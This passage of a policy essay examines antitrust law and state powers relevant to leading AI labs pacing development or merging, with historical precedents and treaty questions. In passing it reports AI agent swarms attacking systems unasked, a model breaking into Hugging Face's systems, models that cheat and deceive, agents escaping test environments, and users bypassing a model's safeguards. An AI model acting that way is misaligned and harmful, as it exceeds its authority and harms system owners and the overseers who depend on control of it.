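Congress could also write a new exemption for AI. It has made small exemptions before. A 2015 law let companies share information about cyberattacks, and after the MIT case Congress let universities agree on common principles for financial aid if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. A 2022 lawsuit accused a group of elite universities of breaking that condition, and a dozen of them settled for about $320 million in total while denying wrongdoing. If Congress made an AI exemption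 depend on good safety practice, the labs would face the same risk, because a customer could sue them for falling short.

| Route | Protection from the federal government | Protection from states and customers | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states that it does not intend to sue, but can change its mind | None | Safety research and testing, and anything else the department will accept |
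| Notification under the research Act | The rule of reason applies | The rule of reason applies, and damages are limited to the actual loss | Joint research, but probably not a promise to stop separate frontier training |
| Section 708 | A defence for companies that keep to the approved plan | The same defence | Possibly a pacing agreement, if the government wants one |
| New statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Whatever Congress chooses | Anything, including a merger |

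### How the dispute began

In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned the labs not to share information or collaborate illegally, though he said he wanted American AI to be a giant in the world, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, the Associated Press reports. Earlier in the year, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress has to pass that bill every year, so legislators often add measures to it that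 might not pass alone. It is unclear whether the exemption is still in the bill.

The question became a public argument on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two developments had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of agents in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

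Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can cheat and deceive, so an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
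2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that some forms of coordination under the second step were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The government could mediate the labs' talks, or stay out of them and "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

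That wording is narrower than the plan it was meant to serve. A waiver for conversations would let Anthropic and OpenAI discuss how fast their models should improve, but it would not clearly protect them if they then agreed on a limit and kept to it, which is what would slow the race. Much of the later argument arose because opponents attacked an exemption for a slowdown, while Amodei's literal request was for permission to talk.

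### Agreement, then suspicion

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted, "Dario is right." Hassabis also supported the essay and connected it to the standards body he had proposed in July. But Altman disagreed with Amodei about the law, writing that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" or for legislation before starting work. Altman is right if the work consists of evaluators and shared safety tests, but he was taking a considerable legal risk if it includes a speed limit.

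Three days later, OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks. The policy chief was probably referring to the talks that produced the planned Standards Authority.

On the same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the administration's view. He told an audience at Georgetown University that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that he thought such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was speaking for himself, but his opinion matters to the labs because his agency could sue them.

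President Trump had meanwhile rejected the calls for regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws to let them collaborate. He thought they might collude and stifle competition.

The administration has also called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which attributes the phrase to the administration as a whole. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. According to Law360, the companies are asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, much more than Amodei's narrow waiver.

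### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of breaking section 1 by agreeing to slow down. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and are asking for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

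The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress in an essay that the heads of three rival labs endorsed within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint emphasizes Amodei's remark that coordination would let labs slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The complaint also alleges that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

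The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a steady supply of better models, so if the models improve more slowly, the same $20 buys less. Economists would accept that reasoning in principle, but the loss is very hard to measure, because nobody knows how good the models would have been without an agreement. The plaintiffs do not claim that prices rose, and they concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product, but they argue that the companies' incentives to invest and release models have already changed.

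The labs have a reasonable answer to the charge of conspiracy. When Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, he was stating an opinion, and his only promise, to let in evaluators, does not limit how fast OpenAI can go. The law also allows companies to lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt competition, and much of what the labs have said is addressed to Washington. But their private talks could be a bigger problem than their public posts. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the labs' messages to each other, and a single message about delaying a release might be stronger evidence than the whole essay.

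The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. No court has decided whether there was an agreement, and as of early October the judge had not certified a class.

### The experts and the November essay

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which a panel of antitrust experts answered whether agreements to slow down AI need special protection. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that the rule of reason can deal with honest safety work, but that guidance from the agencies, such as prompt business review letters, would help.

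One expert objected to that position because agencies that approved a slowdown for making AI safer would be excusing harm to competition for a reason unrelated to competition. The engineers' case arguably forbids this, and other industries would soon ask for the same treatment for their own good causes. Another expert wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber chose the experts, so they suggest the range of professional opinion but not how common each view is.

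Amodei returned to the subject the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit set by statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs that slowed down together to obey the law would not be conspiring and so would not need an exemption.

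### Who has the better argument

The first argument for an exemption is that a lab achieves little by slowing down alone. In Gan's model of three labs, a common speed limit reduces risk far more than one lab's restraint, which supports Amodei on this point. Fear of the law can also prevent legal cooperation, as one of the Chamber's experts who opposed an exemption conceded. An engineer or mid-level manager has to phone a competitor about a dangerous model, and their company's lawyers will be thinking about triple damages. The subscribers' lawsuit, filed six days after the essay appeared, is unlikely to have reassured them.

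Critics reply that a slowdown would suit the companies that are ahead. If every lab must improve at the same pace, a lab six months behind stays six months behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race. But he points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This objection would hold even if Anthropic's motives were entirely sincere, since the other labs would still be giving up their chance to overtake it.

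The subscribers' lawyers also raise accountability. They object to competitors settling the matter among themselves, but not to one company deciding to slow down or to the companies asking Congress for rules or even an exemption. One of the Chamber's experts likewise preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the big developers have already shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public.

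I find the critics more convincing than Amodei about the slowdown, but I lean towards him on the conversations. If officials believe that AI is moving too fast, they can set a limit that also binds Meta, xAI and anyone else who sells in the United States. A private agreement would leave those companies free to overtake the labs that signed it. But the labs know things about their unreleased models that officials do not, and a rule against discussing them would help nobody. An exemption could cover such talks if a government lawyer attended and the labs kept a record that the public could eventually read. Section 708 already works roughly this way.

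Amodei's forecast period for a dangerous swarm ends between March and September 2027, and Congress may not pass a speed limit by then. If it does not, a supervised agreement between labs, though flawed, might be the only available way to slow development.

American permission would also not apply abroad. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so the labs cannot request an equivalent waiver there. Under European law, companies judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits outweigh its harm, and that judgment is tested if someone challenges the agreement. The European Commission's soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers only sustainability standards.

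### What a law permitting a merger would have to say

None of this would let the labs merge. A waiver for safety conversations would protect the people who take part in them, and an exemption for a pacing agreement would protect companies that slow down while remaining separate. To allow a merger, Congress would have to set aside the Clayton Act as well, and settle several questions that the labs have not raised.

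An exemption would have to identify the companies and the deal. Congress has passed such a law for direct competitors at least once, in 1966, when it allowed two rival football leagues, the NFL and the AFL, to merge on the condition that the number of teams increased. The leagues won over two powerful Louisiana politicians who could get the measure through, and New Orleans received a team within weeks. The condition protected fans from getting less football. A law for the AI labs could hardly include a similar condition, because a merger for safety is supposed to produce fewer or later models.

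Congress would therefore need a different test and someone to apply it. Railway law offers a possible pattern. A federal board decides whether a merger of large railways is in the public interest, and its approval exempts the deal from the antitrust laws and from state laws that would obstruct it. An AI statute could tell an agency to approve a merger only if it found that the merger would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe and that a common speed limit would not do the same. Judging by Gan's model, the agency would struggle to make the second finding.

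The law would also have to explicitly override state antitrust law, which federal antitrust law normally leaves in force. Otherwise, California could sue to block a merger that Congress had approved. Congress would have to decide separately whether to override the powers of the attorneys general over the OpenAI Foundation, because those powers protect charitable assets, not competition.

Approval of a merger would not automatically excuse the merged company's later conduct, and section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits a monopolist from shutting out its rivals. If the merged lab bought up chips to keep xAI from overtaking it, xAI could sue. Congress could give the lab immunity for that too, but it would be allowing the part of the plan that most resembles Altman's "Eliezer plan". It would make more sense to leave section 2 in force and attach conditions like those for the rocket venture, with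 outside audits and fair access to models for customers and for companies that build on them.

An expiry date would cause the most trouble. When the exemption for universities ended in 2022, they only had to stop coordinating. If a merger exemption ended after five years, the government could sue to split the company, which would restart the race. If it never ended, Congress would have created a permanent monopoly to deal with what might be a temporary danger. Congress could instead approve the merger permanently but require the company to renew its right to withhold models from the market every few years. The owners would then know the company would survive, but its managers would have to keep showing that the delays were making AI safer.

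## What governments would have to do

An antitrust exemption would allow the labs to merge but not require them to. The US government could also press them into merging, or it could own or direct the merged body. Its existing powers partly cover granting an exemption and pressing the labs, but it would need new laws and a lot of money to own or direct the merged body.

### Permitting a merger

Federal officials could allow a merger for a while by not suing, but only an act of Congress could protect it from lawsuits by states, customers and the next administration. Officials would also have to deal with the labs' foreign shareholders and staff.

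Foreign state funds have invested in both companies, for example Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI and Singapore's GIC in Anthropic. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, examines deals that would give foreigners control of an American business. In sensitive industries, it also examines smaller stakes that bring influence or access to technology. The president can block such a deal or make the foreign investor sell. Small stakes in a merged American company would probably pass review, but a laboratory with foreign governments on its council would face a much stricter one.

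The merged lab might also need export licences. If the Commerce Department put frontier models under export controls, the lab's foreign researchers would need a licence to work on them, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export.

### Pressing the labs to merge

The mildest pressure governments could apply is financial. They could fund a joint training run, or refuse to buy from labs that stayed separate. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One such contract is about 0.02 percent of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend, so no lab would give up its independence to keep it. The Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.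 Anthropic kept those limits and still raised $81 billion in November.

Export controls are a much stronger tool. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The wording quoted in Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. They were offline for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

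A senior Trump administration official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with its models' weaknesses had led to the export controls on them, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The administration lifted the controls once Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere.

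Officials could threaten a lab with another such order unless it agreed to merge. Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review, so to win in court the lab would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution. The lab would have a fair argument, because the export laws exist to keep technology away from dangerous users abroad and have nothing to do with who owns an American company.

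The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the president give direct orders. Title I allows the president to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If officials sent the next year's supply of advanced chips to a joint training project before any lab could buy its own, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be separate companies, but only the joint project could train the largest models. This is probably the closest the executive branch could come to ordering a merger, and nobody has tried anything like it.

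The labs would object that the Act concerns contracts and supplies, not the ownership of companies. The Supreme Court also expects clear wording from Congress before officials use an old law to reorganise a major industry, as it held in 2022 when it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power over electricity generation.

Most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a bill in Congress would extend them for five years. If Congress misses such a deadline, the president cannot issue these orders until Congress renews the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the most recent in October and November 2025. The section on CFIUS is among the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense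 Production Act* (2025).

### Owning or directing the result

In June 2026 Donald Trump said that the US government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, though Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The government had already taken about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, in exchange for grants.

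A 10 percent stake in each company would give the government little say over a merger, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would keep their special voting rights. As an ordinary shareholder, the government could do little more than recommend that the companies combine.

A golden share, which carries a veto over particular decisions, would be more useful. The US government received one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The government could bargain for that share because the buyer was foreign and needed its approval. CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment, would not have the same leverage over a merger between two American labs.

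Taking the companies against their owners' will would be a much bigger step. The main case on the subject is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The mill owners sued. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that he had it from neither. He gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

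Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when it goes against Congress's wishes. If Congress has been silent, the result is likely to depend on events. Jackson put Truman in the weakest position, because Congress had provided other ways to handle the strike and had chosen not to include seizure.

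A president who seized the AI labs by executive order would face a similar legal problem. When Truman seized the steel mills, the Defense Production Act still contained a power to requisition property, but his lawyers conceded that he had not met its conditions. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress does not want presidents to have it.

One narrower seizure law is still in force, a provision of the Military Selective Service Act. It lets the president order products that Congress has approved for the armed forces and take over the plant of a producer that refuses to supply them. It is doubtful whether an AI model would qualify as such a product. Even if it did, the law would not let officials merge three companies or stop them from serving civilians.

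Even with a new statute, the government would have to pay for the labs. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts normally set this at market value. At their late November valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $2.85 trillion, around 40 percent of what the federal government spends in a year. That price does not include Google DeepMind, and paying it would not stop researchers from resigning. Officials could not copy the model weights for free, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. They also could not rely on the threat of a takeover to lower the price, because courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project.

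Forbidding the labs to train separately would be far cheaper. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would do more useful work. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation, because it had not taken possession of the mines. Congress could similarly ban very large training runs outside an approved project. The labs would still own their businesses, and would have a strong reason to join the project.

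| Power | To permit a merger | To press for one | To own or direct the result | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement and funding | Contracts for the merged lab | Money for joint work only | Terms in contracts, or shares that owners agree to sell | Enough money for frontier training |
| Export controls | Licences for foreign staff and customers | Threats against labs that stay out, at some legal risk | Control over which countries get models | Explicit authority to link licences to a merger |
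| Defense Production Act orders | Not needed | Priority for a joint project in the supply of chips | Orders for particular work | Power to combine companies |
| Foreign investment review | Clearance for foreign shareholders | Little use against American owners | Conditions on foreign members or investors | Power over purely American deals |
| Compulsory purchase | Not needed | No credible threat without a statute | No general power | A statute and the compensation |

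### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

The US government has pushed rivals into sharing technology before. By 1917 Wright-Martin and Curtiss owned the patents that almost every American aircraft maker needed. Wright-Martin, which held the Wright brothers' patent, was asking each manufacturer for 5 percent of the price of every aircraft and at least $10,000 a year. The army and navy would soon need thousands of aircraft, and the manufacturers were afraid of being sued.

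In March Congress gave the two services $1 million to acquire the basic patents by purchase, condemnation (compulsory purchase) or any other means. A federal advisory committee then proposed a pool, and the companies agreed to it in July. Each member could use the others' patents for a flat fee, initially $200 per aircraft. Of that, Wright-Martin received $135 and Curtiss $40, until each had collected $2 million. The attorney general advised in October that the arrangement did not break antitrust law.

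The pool settled the patent dispute but did not produce the air fleet that Congress wanted. American factories built mostly training aircraft and a bomber of British design, and no American-designed fighter fought at the front. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argued in a 2015 article that the patents had never really held up production, and that officials had used the story to get the patents cheaply. The Justice Department sued to end the pool in 1972, on the grounds that companies had less reason to invest in research if their competitors would share the results. The pool ended in 1975.

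The way Congress applied pressure is relevant to AI. It provided both the power to take the patents and the money to pay for them, and the companies settled within five months without a seizure. But they shared only their inventions, and went on competing with their own factories, designs and customers. The aim in 1917 was also to build aircraft faster. Patents are public, so pooling them does not create a new secret to steal. The closest AI equivalent would be a pool of safety methods that every lab could use, and the labs would still be racing each other as before.

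### The wartime rubber programme

Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. A federal lending agency had set up the Rubber Reserve Company in 1940, first to stockpile rubber and later to organise production of synthetic rubber. In December 1941 Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers agreed to share their patents and research. The following March the programme chose a common recipe, known as GR-S. Progress was too slow at first, and in September a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch recommended putting one official in charge of the whole programme. President Roosevelt did so.

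The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants. It owned them, while rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them under contract. American output of GR-S rose from 231 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1945.

The government kept the main plants after the war ended in 1945, partly because of the Korean War. In 1955 it sold most of them to private companies, many of which had been running them. The programme was very successful at producing rubber but seems to have been less successful at research. The economist Robert Solo, who studied the programme for a Senate committee in the 1950s, criticised its postwar research. Companies had to share what they discovered in the programme, but they could save their best ideas for their own laboratories.

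The rubber programme is a better precedent for a government-led AI project than the patent pool is. The government could own the data centres and the weights of one base model, and pay the labs to train it. It would not need to buy the labs, which could go back to their own businesses afterwards. Money would be a bigger problem than it was for rubber. The rubber plants would cost about $13 billion today, whereas the Stargate partners planned to invest $100 billion in AI data centres at the start and $500 billion over four years.

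The rubber companies also had an easier task, because they knew roughly what they were trying to make and every extra ton helped. An AI project meant to improve safety would sometimes have to stop production, and the military would press its managers not to. Ending the programme would be difficult too. Selling the rubber plants gave the country a competitive industry, but selling copies of a frontier model to several companies would start the race again.

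### What a treaty would have to settle

In Altman's description, the merged body would supply its new models to cooperating countries. The United States could do a simple version of this alone by letting a merged American company export to an approved list of countries. The Commerce Department could remove a country from the list at its discretion. A laboratory owned by several governments would need either a treaty, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or an agreement approved by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress.

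Governments drafting an AI treaty would first have to define "cooperating". One model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Members of an AI treaty might promise to do no large training runs of their own and to let inspectors check their data centres, in return for access to the shared models. The United States would have to accept the same rule, because if it kept the right to train separately, the treaty would do little more than protect the American lead.

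The argument over money and the site might resemble the one over ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45 percent as host, and the others pay about 9 percent each. France and Japan competed for the site for a year and a half. Japan gave way in 2005 in exchange for extra contracts, a fifth of the staff posts and the right to choose the first director-general. Governments would compete much harder to host an AI laboratory, because the host could send in soldiers and take the chips and the weights. The members could spread the data centres over several countries, but large training runs work best with the chips close together, so one site would probably still matter most.

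Members would also need to know what access they were getting. They might get copies of the weights to run in their own countries, which would make theft and misuse far more likely, or only a connection to a model running elsewhere. The treaty would have to say whether members' armed forces could use the models, who got priority when chips were scarce, and who could suspend a member.

Security rules would affect who could work at the merged laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. If the United States insisted on vetting everyone, other members would say that it controlled the laboratory, but if each country vetted its own people, the security of the model weights would depend on the least careful member's vetting.

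Voting could follow the International Monetary Fund's model. The most important decisions there need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, so the United States can block them on its own. Requiring 85 percent to start a training run would give the United States and other large contributors a veto. A much lower threshold for halting a run would let a few other countries stop the project, so American negotiators would probably dislike it.

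Finally, the treaty would have to deal with countries that stayed out. Members could refuse to sell them advanced chips and the machines that make them. This makes some smaller places unusually important, especially Taiwan and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. China would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Taiwan got round a similar problem at the World Trade Organization by joining as a "separate customs territory".

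### What allies would want, and whether China could join

American allies would want a guarantee that nobody in Washington could switch off the models they use. The order of 12 June gave them good reason to ask, because it cut off customers in allied countries along with everyone else.

Under a 1943 agreement, British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and Britain and the United States shared the work. Congress, most of which had not known about the agreement, ended most of that cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain then spent six years building its own bomb. An ally that remembered this would want Congress to approve a merged AI project in advance. It would also want some of the data centres on its own soil and enough of its own researchers in the project to carry on if the Americans left. Each of these would also make it easier for the ally to leave and compete.

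China could in principle join the merger. It is a full member of ITER, the international fusion project, and its engineers have built major parts of the reactor. But fusion power is decades away and has little immediate military value, so space is a closer comparison. Congress has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, and China built its own space station.

The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed over which side had to make concessions first, and an AI treaty would raise the same question. In 1946 Baruch, the US representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and would not give up its veto over punishments. An AI treaty would put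 China in much the same position if China had to stop frontier training while American engineers still ran the best models. The two sides could slow down in stages, with inspections at each one, but China would need some protection against the Americans withdrawing partway through.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Its stated aims were cooperation and access to AI for poorer countries. A common inspectorate, or even a few shared safety rules, seems much more likely to include both the United States and China than a shared laboratory, because neither country would have to hand over its best model.

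### Where governments stand in late 2026

Trump's public position on AI controls has shifted repeatedly. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, he said his administration was considering controls but must not fall behind China (Sinkewicz 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). In September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

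Trump's main initiative is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and personnel director Scott Kupor. The Force has no budget and no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments, so one of the Force's leaders could end up taking two of the labs to court.

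The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents, and the leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body.

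Michael made the bluntest threat. In an interview published on 19 October, he said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He cited the June order as an example. By his account, after the government found that users could get past a model's safeguards, Anthropic refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* says the labs would face controls if they did not cooperate with the government. In the interview as reported, Michael did not ask the labs to merge.

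European governments have put more into law. In May the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding international treaty on AI. It commits its members to protect people from harmful uses of AI, but it does not create a shared laboratory. The EU also has an AI Act, although it has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

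Europe mainly wants to build more models of its own. At a summit in Dublin in November, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. The purpose is to give European companies and scientists the means to train large models themselves. That would add competitors, so the scheme doesn't support the Demis plan, even though von der Leyen compared it to a CERN for AI when she launched it in 2025.

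No government appears to have endorsed a merger of the leading labs. American and European officials have backed reporting, testing, standards and, in Trump's case, public shareholdings, none of which requires the labs to merge. The nearest thing to official support for consolidation came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But the commission's aim was to build it before China did, and Congress has not set up such a programme.

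Some people outside government want the state to go further and take ownership of the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes public ownership, noting that people have made similar demands in every major technological revolution. Ownership is a separate question from merging. The government could nationalise all three labs and leave them competing, much as the US nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have competed since the 1950s under a single public owner.
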